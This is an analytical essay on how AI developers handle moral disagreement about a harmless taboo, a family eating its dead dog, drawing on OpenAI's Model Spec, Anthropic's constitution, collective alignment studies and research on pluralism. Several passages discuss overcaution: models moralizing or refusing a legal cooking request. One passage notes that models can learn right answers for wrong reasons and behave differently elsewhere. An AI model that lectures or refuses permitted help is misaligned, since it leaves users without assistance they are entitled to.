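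Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* used human labels for helpfulness but a language model's labels for harmlessness. The model received a prompt, two replies and a written principle, and judged which reply fitted the principle better. The probability it gave to each answer became the training label. If it gives 0.6 to reply C, which condemns the family, and 0.4 to reply P, which permits the meal, the reward model learns a score gap of 0.41, the same as if 60 of 100 raters had preferred C. But the 0.6 measures how one model applies one principle rather than how people voted, and a different principle could reverse the preference. A principle against approving of cruelty to animals might favor C, while a principle against preaching would probably favor P.

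### The neutral default in OpenAI's Model Spec

The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, gives separate instructions for facts, personal tastes and moral questions (OpenAI, 2025). On a moral question such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should generally present laws, social norms and cultural perspectives "without taking a stance". It should clearly say that fundamental human rights violations, such as slavery, are wrong. OpenAI has since revised the document, but the summary of the August 2026 update in its *Model Release Notes* mentions only teenagers, false premises and a few small edits, with no change on moral questions.

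Eating a dead dog violates nobody's human rights, so the default answer appears to be D. But OpenAI also wants straightforward answers where there is "no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective", and one of its examples comes close to a harmless taboo act. A user asks whether it is okay to enjoy reading hardcore erotica with their wife, a private act with no victim that some religious people would condemn. The approved reply is that this is "perfectly okay" as long as it feels consensual and both are comfortable, which is reply P.

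If a member of the family asked whether it was okay to have eaten the dog, either example could serve as a precedent. OpenAI does not explain when a harmless act counts as a contested moral question and when it counts as a private choice. Jonas, the invented rater who cares about purity, may consider the couple's reading just as contested as euthanasia.

Choosing D doesn't remove the aggregation problem either. OpenAI asks models to give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support", which raises the question of whose acceptance counts. A reply that seemed balanced to the lower-class adults in Recife, most of whom condemned the dog meal, would look slanted to the students in Philadelphia.

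Several other rules bear on the dog story:

- **Moralizing.** When a user asks whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder, OpenAI rejects a reply that calls adoption the better choice, for its "overly moralistic tone". A model that volunteered a lecture about pets to someone who only wanted to know how to cook the meat would probably fail the same test.
- **Cultural difference.** Models should give context for less mainstream traditions and describe them with respect. In OpenAI's example about the jirga, a council of elders in Afghanistan and Pakistan, the approved reply mentions criticism on human rights grounds, and the rejected one says modern courts should replace the councils. By analogy, a model could mention objections to eating dogs but should not treat the countries where people do it as backward.
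- **Offensive but legal content.** OpenAI restricts erotica and extreme gore outside contexts such as science, history, news and art. A model could therefore discuss the meal but decline to describe the butchering in gruesome detail.
- **The law.** Models should not help with illicit behavior. Laws about dog meat differ, so the same request for a recipe might get different treatment in different places.

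The rule on erotica shows why a model's refusal is poor evidence that it judges an act to be wrong. Under the same document, a model should reassure the couple about their reading but decline to write explicit material for them.

Neutrality is only a default. Users can ask for an argument that the family did wrong, and the model should generally write one. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can also set a viewpoint. In one example, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the end user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI does not want outside customization to bias answers in ChatGPT itself. Still, testing a model through one company's app may reveal more about that company's instructions than about what the model learned from raters.

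OpenAI's reason for having models follow a fixed order of instructions is similar to its reason for neutrality. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), training models to obey or disobey based on the company's own view of the good would put OpenAI in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The company still has to decide which questions are contested, and the erotica example shows that it sometimes takes the permissive side.

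### Anthropic's constitution

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 relies more on explained values and judgment than on worked examples. It compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people across deep moral and political divides. By default, Claude should offer balanced information on questions where reasonable people disagree because of their values, and should generally not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. It may acknowledge having a view and politely decline to share it.

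This again suggests D for the dog question, but less firmly. The family's dinner isn't a hot-button political issue like abortion, and a user who asks whether the family did wrong has invited an opinion. Anthropic also warns against deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy. A model could follow the constitution by describing both sides, or by saying which it finds more persuasive and why. The text doesn't settle whether C or P is more persuasive.

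The two companies largely agree on moralizing. Anthropic counts unrequested lectures as overcaution, along with needless caveats and refusals based on unlikely harms. Apart from a short list of absolute prohibitions, it asks Claude to weigh the value of a request against its possible harm, so offensiveness alone would not usually justify refusing a story about the meal. It also asks Claude to be wary of reducing the world's diversity and to act in ways that people from many traditions could accept. Someone who condemns the meal and someone who permits it could both accept D, but no verdict would satisfy them both.

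### What happens when developers ask the public?

OpenAI drew on pilot studies with around 1,000 people when it revised its Model Spec in early 2025. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide about how models should behave and compared their views with the Spec. The participants largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI adopted some changes where they disagreed.

Broad agreement of this kind is reassuring about most rules but is weak evidence about a taboo. If 90 percent of 1,000 people approve of a rule, the 100 who object could all come from one culture. A worldwide sample of that size, spread evenly over 20 countries, would also have only 50 people in each, so a country's result could be off by about 14 percentage points in either direction. People who condemn the dog meal might still want a company's product to stay neutral about it, so their approval of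 the neutral default would not reveal their moral views.

Public demand does not automatically change a rule either. After the first version of the Spec, many users and developers asked for a "grown-up mode". OpenAI kept its restriction on erotica in the October 2025 edition but said it was exploring how to allow such material in age-appropriate contexts. The requests came from people who chose to send feedback, and they may differ from the people who would be most offended.

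In 2023, Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for an AI system and voted on one another's proposals through Polis, an online platform that groups participants by how they vote. The organizers kept statements with support across the groups and left out the divisive ones. About half of the resulting public constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic was using. Anthropic then trained a model on the public version. It performed about as well on language and math as a model trained on Anthropic's version, and showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories.

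Polis scores a statement roughly by multiplying the shares of each group that agree with it, so a principle about eating pets could score very low. Suppose one group votes like the lower-class adults in Recife, 60 percent of whom judged the meal wrong everywhere, and another votes like the students in Philadelphia, 7 percent of whom did. If everyone who judged it wrong everywhere supports the principle "The AI should say that eating a pet is wrong", and no one else does, its score is 0.60 × 0.07, or about 0.04. A principle such as "The AI should describe moral views fairly", with 70 percent support in each group, scores 0.49. The procedure favors D by design. This helps to find rules that people can share, but the final list of principles doesn't record the view of the 60 percent. The real exercise also couldn't have found a division between countries, because all the participants were American.

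### Tests of models' moral judgments

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare models' verdicts on harmless taboo acts with those of people in several countries. The closest is an older test of Delphi, a moral-judgment system that called the act wrong in all five of Haidt's harmless stories, but that test collected no new international sample.

Some evaluations check whether models follow their developers' rules. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers, using AI models as judges. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented OpenAI's own test suite, which uses a small number of examples to cover as many statements in OpenAI's Model Spec as possible. According to OpenAI, newer models comply better, although a small part of the improvement comes from measuring older models against newer rules. A model that answered the dog question with D would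 do well on such a test, but the test wouldn't show which verdict the model would give if it had to choose.

Other researchers look inside the models. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models formed seven pairs, each with a base version, trained only to continue text, and a version further trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave them short moral stories, each about one moral foundation, such as care or sanctity (also called purity).

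As a model processes a story, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Yu and colleagues averaged the activations for sanctity stories and subtracted the average for a comparison set:

sanctity direction = average activation for sanctity stories − average activation for comparison stories

One comparison set described breaches of social convention, which the researchers included because of Turiel's distinction between morality and convention. To check the directions, they tested whether Reddit posts that people had labeled as about sanctity scored higher along the sanctity direction than other posts. They also added multiples of a direction to a model's activations while it answered and measured whether its moral judgments changed.

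Yu and colleagues report that the models separate moral foundations much as people do, that the base versions already have this separation, and that later training selectively changes it. Adding a direction shifted the models' judgments predictably. Yu and colleagues take the separation as support for theories with several moral foundations over theories in which all morality is about harm.

That conclusion is hard to accept for harmless acts. A model could distinguish a story about a corpse from one about bullying because the subjects differ, even if everyone who wrote about either one condemned it as harmful. People can also tell theft from assault without a separate moral foundation for each. Deciding between the theories would require stories about the same taboo act that differ only in whether readers believe it hurts anyone, which is the comparison that separated Marta from Jonas.

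The study includes models from Western and Chinese developers, but comparing models by their developers' home countries is a poor substitute for comparing a model's answers with those of people who live there. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that training on mostly English text skews models toward the values of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, perhaps even when people use them in other languages. If so, models would probably give permissive answers about the dog, as the Philadelphia students did. Delphi gave the opposite answer, so it is uncertain how newer models would respond.

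A proper test could put Haidt's six questions to current models in Portuguese and English and compare the answers with new samples from both countries. It would have to account for temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Suppose a model gives "wrong" a probability of 55 percent and "not wrong" 45 percent. At a temperature of 1, it answers "wrong" in about 55 of 100 runs. At 0.01, the setting Yu and colleagues used, it answers "wrong" practically every time. A hundred identical answers would then look like a consensus even though the model gave the two answers nearly equal probability. Even at a temperature of 1, a hundred runs come from one system and shouldn't be treated as a sample of 100 people.

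### Which training step produced the verdict?

If such a test found that a model condemned the meal, the cause might be raters' preference for replies like C, the original text, a written principle, an AI judge, or an instruction that the app's developer added. Models can also depart from the rules their developers wrote. OpenAI says this can happen because training lags behind a revised rule, accidentally teaches something inconsistent with it, or misses unusual cases (the dog story is one). It adds that a model can learn the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere.

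A developer could narrow down the source of a model's moral judgments by asking the same questions of the base model, the model after training on example answers, and the model after preference training. If the base model rated a harmless taboo act as wrong 70 percent of the time and the final model did so 20 percent of the time, something in the later training made it more permissive. To find out whether the raters were responsible, the developer would have to repeat the preference training with the same prompts and rules but labels from different people. Outsiders usually can't make these comparisons because companies rarely release the intermediate versions or the labels.

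## Should the disagreement be preserved or discarded?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules both point toward reply D, which describes the disagreement over the family that ate its dog. But should that description include both sides? Suppose a developer has ruled out guessing, misreading and false beliefs, and knows that a rater like Jonas thinks it is wrong to eat a pet even if nobody gets hurt. The developer could discard his objection and train the system to treat acts without a victim as acceptable, or preserve the objection so that it still affects what the system says.

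### The case for discarding it

The best-known argument for ignoring Jonas comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which holds that society may use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* explains that this harm principle rules out coercing people because an act is immoral, offends others, or harms only the person who does it. For example, the state may not stop a man from smashing his own furniture just because his neighbor finds it distasteful.

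Feinberg's *Some Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate* defines liberalism as the position that preventing harm or offense to other people is the only legitimate reason for a criminal prohibition. Legal moralism, the rival position, holds that the state may forbid some acts because they are immoral, even if they neither harm nor offend anyone. According to Haidt and colleagues, Feinberg considered legal moralism neither legitimate nor practical in Western societies. On his analysis, people should be free to do everything in the harmless stories.

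Defenders of the harm principle differ over which reasons can justify legal coercion. The table compares Mill and Feinberg with the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Joseph Raz.

| | Harm to others | Offense to others | Harm to oneself | Immorality alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill | Yes | No | No | No |
| Feinberg | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Hart | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| Raz | Yes | No | Sometimes | No |

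If the meat might make the family sick, Hart and Raz could see a reason to intervene, but Mill and Feinberg could not. None of them would accept Jonas's reason. Mill worried about legal punishment and also about the pressure of public opinion. An AI system can't imprison anyone, but it might add to that pressure if it told millions of users that a private dinner was wrong.

Disgust is also a poor guide to what is wrong. The bioethicist John Harris argued that what disgusts us has no necessary connection to what we have good reason to consider unethical. Many people seem to accept this about their own reactions. In the 1993 interviews, 72 percent of adults said it would bother them to see the family eat its dog, but only 36 percent judged the meal wrong everywhere. So at least half of those who would have been bothered did not judge it wrong everywhere.

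The most serious argument for discarding purity norms is that people have used them against minorities. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that disgust has driven racism, antisemitism, sexism and homophobia. In the late 1950s the British judge Patrick Devlin described his country's "general abhorrence of homosexuality". A reward model trained on British raters of that time would probably have learned to condemn a gay couple, even though their relationship was private, consensual and harmless. The preference labels would not have shown that this norm was any less justified than the one against eating pets.

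### Does a limit on the law settle what is wrong?

Mill and Feinberg were asking when society may use force, not whether the family did wrong. Some of the people interviewed in 1993 thought the harmless acts were wrong everywhere but still opposed any interference. Mill thought we may reason with and try to persuade people whose conduct we consider bad. The harm principle therefore doesn't exclude reply C, which condemns the meal but forces nobody to do anything.

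Legal moralists recognize the difference too. The best known of them, Devlin, held that immorality gives society a reason to forbid an act, but that privacy and liberty can outweigh it. He thought homosexuality was immoral, yet believed the law should tolerate consensual sex in private, though not cruelty to animals. A follower of Devlin and a follower of Mill might agree that no one should interfere with the family and still disagree about whether C or P, the reply that permits the meal, is correct.

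A developer who derives P from the harm principle must also assume that only harm can make an act wrong. That assumption is one moral outlook among others, close to what Shweder called the code of autonomy.

Rule-writers may also adopt this outlook just because it is easy to agree on. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, Kass (1998) complained that ethicists on American government commissions had found utilitarianism, which judges acts by their benefits and harms, the only ethical vocabulary every participant would accept. He added that people who take the liberal approach to cloning dismiss any worry beyond consent and bodily injury as merely "symbolic". A company that writes rules for a worldwide product faces similar pressure to talk only about harm, but a vocabulary everyone accepts may still be incomplete.

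People with different morals can also disagree about what counts as harm, because the idea is partly moral. Someone who loses a tennis match or goes out of business because a rival has a better product may suffer badly. Feinberg did not count these losses as harms in the relevant sense, because nobody had wronged the loser. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this builds a moral judgment into his definition. If a neighbor is deeply distressed to learn about the dog, a developer who counts only harm must still decide whether the family wronged the neighbor.

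The argument about minorities is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on the premise that only harm is wrong. According to this argument, the norms themselves harm people. But some purity norms do much more harm than others. A family can easily eat something else for dinner, whereas a norm against gay relationships rules out much of what makes a life go well. Haidt drew a similar distinction in a 2013 interview, saying that about 5 percent of people are gay, so society should try to overcome its disgust, while very few people need sex with animals to live a full life.

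On this approach, a developer could preserve the norm against eating pets and discard the norm against gay relationships. This seems sensible, but it partly concedes Mill's case, because the developer would be choosing which purity norms to keep by looking at whom they hurt. Keeping the norm against eating pets also has a drawback, since a system that condemned eating dog would be condemning people in every country where dog is ordinary food.

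### The case for preserving it

If Shweder is right that many cultures treat duty and spiritual purity as moral matters, Jonas hasn't misunderstood what morality is about. Discarding his label would remove a kind of moral judgment that much of the world makes. Lower-class adults in Recife called the harmless acts at least a little wrong 91 percent of the time. A developer who treats those answers as errors needs a reason to think the Recife adults are wrong and the Philadelphia students are right.

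Kass, an American bioethicist, gives a reason to take such judgments seriously even when people cannot defend them. He was arguing for a ban on human cloning, which most people found repugnant. He conceded that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. But he thought that in crucial cases repugnance expresses a wisdom that reason cannot fully put into words. His examples included incest between a father and a consenting daughter, mutilating a corpse, eating human flesh, rape and murder. He argued that people's horror at these acts is not suspect just because they cannot fully justify it.

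Kass therefore considered widespread horror to be evidence of wrongdoing that stands unless someone rebuts it. He put the burden of argument on those who dismiss the horror as timidity or superstition, whereas Mill and Feinberg put it on whoever wants to restrict an act. Much of the dispute about harmless taboos is over who bears this burden, because neither side can prove much about the family's dinner.

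Rape and murder support Kass less well than his other examples. They have victims, so we can explain why they are wrong without appealing to disgust, and our horror at them does not show that disgust is reliable when there is no victim. Kass gives no independent way to recognize the crucial cases, so someone in the 1950s who was repelled by homosexuality could have claimed the same inexpressible wisdom. It is also unclear whether repugnance is supposed to show us what matters or only to warn us that something we already value is under threat. If it is a warning, Jonas should be able to name what he values, such as loyalty to an animal that trusted the family, and others can then judge whether it matters.

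Kass appeals to horror that people generally share. The case against the dog meal is weak by that standard, because even in Recife few students shared the lower-class adults' verdict.

Another argument for preserving Jonas's view holds even if the view is wrong. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems should reflect the diversity of the people they serve. They point out that many modern societies value the acceptance of competing views for its own sake, that people deliberate better when they encounter diverse ideas, and that unfairness increases when many decision makers rely on the same algorithm. Someone who believes that eating a pet is degrading uses the same systems as everyone else, and has no alternative if all of them treat that belief as a mistake.

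### Common beliefs and dissenters

A norm can be widespread and still be unjustified. Devlin came close to denying this. He held that a lawmaker should look for "not the true belief but the common belief", because a society that stops enforcing its shared morality will disintegrate. Hart replied that a society needs some shared morality, such as rules against violence and dishonesty, but can survive changes in its other moral beliefs. Some societies also may not deserve to survive unchanged. Stricter enforcement might have prolonged apartheid in South Africa without making its racial rules right.

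Devlin did not follow his own rule consistently. He wanted the law to respect privacy and liberty, and never suggested that it should stop doing so if ordinary people ceased to care about them. A developer who preserves purity norms because they are popular will probably be inconsistent in the same way. Most companies would not let their system endorse racial segregation even if a majority of raters in some country favored it, so popularity can't be their only standard.

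Groups also contain dissenters. Lower-class adults in Recife were the most condemning adult group, but 40 percent of them did not judge the dog meal wrong everywhere, and 43 percent did not want anyone to stop or punish the family. A system that told users from poor neighborhoods in Recife that the meal was wrong, out of respect for their culture, would misrepresent the views of two in five of them. Dissenters may also have the most to lose from their group's norms, as a gay man in a religious town would if a system adopted the majority's view of him.

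These objections are much stronger against letting a group's norm decide the verdict than against reporting that the norm exists. The argument from fair representation therefore supports reply D better than reply C. A person who condemns the meal can reasonably ask the system to describe that view and the reasons for it accurately, but has no obvious claim to have the system tell other users that the view is true.

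### Keeping the values and correcting the facts

Whether to preserve or discard the disagreement would matter less if raters shared values and disagreed only about facts. A developer could then ask people how much different harms matter to them, combine the answers, and take the facts from the best available evidence. We already handle many medical questions this way. If someone opposes a safe medicine because they think it is poison, we share their wish to avoid poison and correct the belief.

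For Marta and Jonas in the earlier model, this means keeping each rater's weights on harm and purity but replacing their guesses about harm with one shared estimate. If that estimate is 0, Marta's condemnation disappears and most of Jonas's remains.

The 1993 interviews give a rough idea of how many people are like Marta. In them, 23 percent of adults said the family that ate its dog might harm itself, mostly by getting sick, and 10 percent named some other victim. Suppose that a third of the 30 lower-class adults in Recife named a victim, and that all of those who did judged the meal wrong everywhere but would have changed their minds if corrected. The number who judged it wrong everywhere would then fall from 18 (60 percent) to 8 (about 27 percent). Even with these generous assumptions, that is well above the 2 in 30 among Philadelphia students. However, some of the 8 might have had a risk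 in mind that they did not mention, so the effect could be larger.

The 1993 results from Haidt and colleagues provide a second test. When they kept only acts that people called harmless and offensive, the class gap in universalizing remained. The table shows how this filter affected the share of answers that favored stopping or punishing the person, averaged over all five stories.

| Adults | All answers | Only acts they called harmless and offensive |
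|---|---|---|
| Recife, lower class | 63% | 65% |
| Recife, higher class | 35% | 47% |
| Porto Alegre, lower class | 57% | 60% |
| Porto Alegre, higher class | 34% | 41% |
| Philadelphia, lower class | 63% | 78% |
| Philadelphia, higher class | 19% | 16% |

The class gap narrowed in both Brazilian cities and widened in Philadelphia, from 44 to 62 points. In every city, most answers from lower-class respondents favored stopping or punishing someone they said had hurt nobody. The figures in the last column would be close to zero if people wanted to interfere only because they saw harm. Correcting people's beliefs about harm would therefore leave much of this disagreement in place.

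It is also unclear who should correct some of the beliefs. A vet can say whether the meat was safe. But a few adults in the 1993 study thought the son who broke his promise had hurt his dead mother's spirit, and others said the woman who cut up the flag had harmed the country. The belief in Bhubaneswar about the son who ate chicken is similar. A developer who sets the chance of harm to 0 in these cases takes a position on religion, or on what it means to harm a country.

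Even when raters agree on the facts, the developer still has to combine their values. Suppose a share q of the raters are like Jonas, with a corrected score of 5, and the rest are like Marta, with a corrected score of 0. The average score is then 5q. In the model, an act counts as wrong at a score of 4 or more, so under averaging the meal counts as wrong only if q is at least 80 percent. Under a majority vote, it counts as wrong if q is more than 50 percent. The two rules therefore give different verdicts when q is above 50 percent but below 80 percent.

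### Three forms of pluralism

The three kinds of reply that Wu and Bodhwani distinguish come from Sorensen and colleagues, who name each one and define it more exactly.

**Overton pluralism** means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if a significant share of the population would agree with it. A developer can add other restrictions, for example on safety.

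To find the reasonable answers, Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population and setting a minimum level of support. Suppose the minimum is 10 percent. Of all 180 adults interviewed in 1993, 36 percent judged the dog meal wrong everywhere, so the system should include that view. Only 7 percent of the Philadelphia students did, so a system that surveyed only them would leave it out. A minimum that is too low can make fringe opinions appear to have equal support. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, although they note that language models struggled to do this.

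Wu and Bodhwani propose two measures for checking such a reply:

coverage = supported views in the reply / all supported views

validity = supported views in the reply / all views in the reply

Suppose people in a town hold three views: that the meal is wrong everywhere, that it is wrong only where custom forbids it, and that it is the family's own business. A reply that gives the first and third views and adds one that nobody holds has a coverage of 2/3 and a validity of 2/3. Adding more invented views would make the reply look more diverse but lower its validity. To make it easier to produce replies that present several perspectives, *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* trains a single small model, whereas an earlier system combined several models.

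**Steerable pluralism** means that a model can answer faithfully from a stated outlook, such as a culture, a philosophy or a value. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) associates it with the user's sovereignty over the system's values. The developer still has to decide which outlooks to allow, since few would let users steer a system toward racial hatred. A broad instruction such as "Answer as a Brazilian" also has no single correct result, because even the two social classes in Recife disagreed widely.

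**Distributional pluralism** means that a model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population do. Standard training seems to reduce it. Sorensen and colleagues used survey questions from several countries to compare models before and after training on human feedback or instructions. They measured the distance between each model's distribution of answers and people's, where 0 means the two are identical. For American respondents, the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma. It rose in nearly every other comparison too. These were small, older models answering multiple-choice questions, so the numbers may not hold for current systems.

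Whichever form a developer chooses, it must also decide whose views count. Wu and Bodhwani treat this as a separate decision, and found no work in their review that measured Overton pluralism within a country or demographic subgroup. This gap is important for harmless taboos because a range of views taken from the whole population could miss one that is common in a particular class or country.

### Three requests about the dog

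The appropriate form depends on what the user wants. The table applies each form to three requests. One user asks whether the family did wrong, and another asks how people in Recife see such a meal. A third, whose own dog has just died in an accident, lives where cooking it is legal and asks how to cook the meat safely. The last column is based on the assumptions that the system matches the 180 adults from 1993 and that everyone who wanted to stop or punish the family would also want the system to refuse to help.

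| Request | Range of reasonable views | Stated outlook | Population's shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the family do wrong? | Describes the main views and the reasons for each | Answers as, for example, a follower of Mill would | Says the meal is wrong everywhere in 36% of conversations |
| How do people in Recife see it? | Reports the views people hold there, with their shares | Explains how one group sees it, such as students | Answers as one randomly chosen resident |
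| How do I cook the meat safely? | Gives safe methods, or adds moral views the user did not ask for | Helps, because the user has decided to eat it | Refuses in 45% of conversations |

Presenting the range of views is the best default for the verdict, because it lets the user weigh the reasons and doesn't require the developer to decide whether Mill or Kass was right. Matching the population is a bad choice because it would leave the verdict to chance. If a user names an outlook, the model can reasonably answer from within it. The developer still has to judge which views are reasonable, and if the user insists on a yes or a no, it must either decline to answer or decide who bears the burden of argument. On Mill's view the family did nothing wrong, but on Kass's view the family must justify itself if the developer thinks the horror is widespread enough.

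The request about Recife is a question of fact, and an answer that omitted purity norms would be false, so the system should preserve them even if the developer thinks they are worthless. A single reply can state what share of residents holds each view, which is more useful than answering as one random resident and hiding the others' views. The developer still has to decide how to divide the population. In 1993, 60 percent of the lower-class adults and 13 percent of the students judged the dog meal wrong everywhere. Pooling equal numbers of each would give 36.5 percent, which describes neither group. A good answer would give both figures and mention that they are old and come from small samples.

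The case for discarding the objection is strongest when the user asks for help. The user has not asked for a moral opinion, so a range of views is useful only on cooking methods. The act is legal and private, and a refusal would restrict what the user can do at home because other people find it disgusting. Advice on safe cooking also reduces the risk of illness that some people in 1993 worried about.

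The harm principle doesn't require the system to help, though. Mill objected to compulsion, and refusing to give someone a recipe doesn't compel them to do anything. A cook who finds the idea degrading may refuse to prepare the meal, and some people would say a company has the same freedom. The developer must therefore decide whether its system is more like that cook, who has a conscience to protect, or a public library, which lends cookbooks without approving of the dishes. The library seems the better comparison for a general-purpose system that many people depend on, but a company that sells a vegetarian cooking assistant could reasonably choose otherwise.

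A reward model scores each reply together with its prompt, so it can learn to treat the three requests differently, but only if the labels reflect the difference. If Jonas prefers replies that condemn eating dogs whatever the user asks, the system will learn from his labels to moralize at someone who wanted a cooking temperature. The developer could ask him to judge replies to the first request by whether they describe his view fairly, to the second by whether they are accurate, and to the third by whether they help. His moral objection would then affect how the system describes the disagreement, but not whether it helps someone with the cooking.
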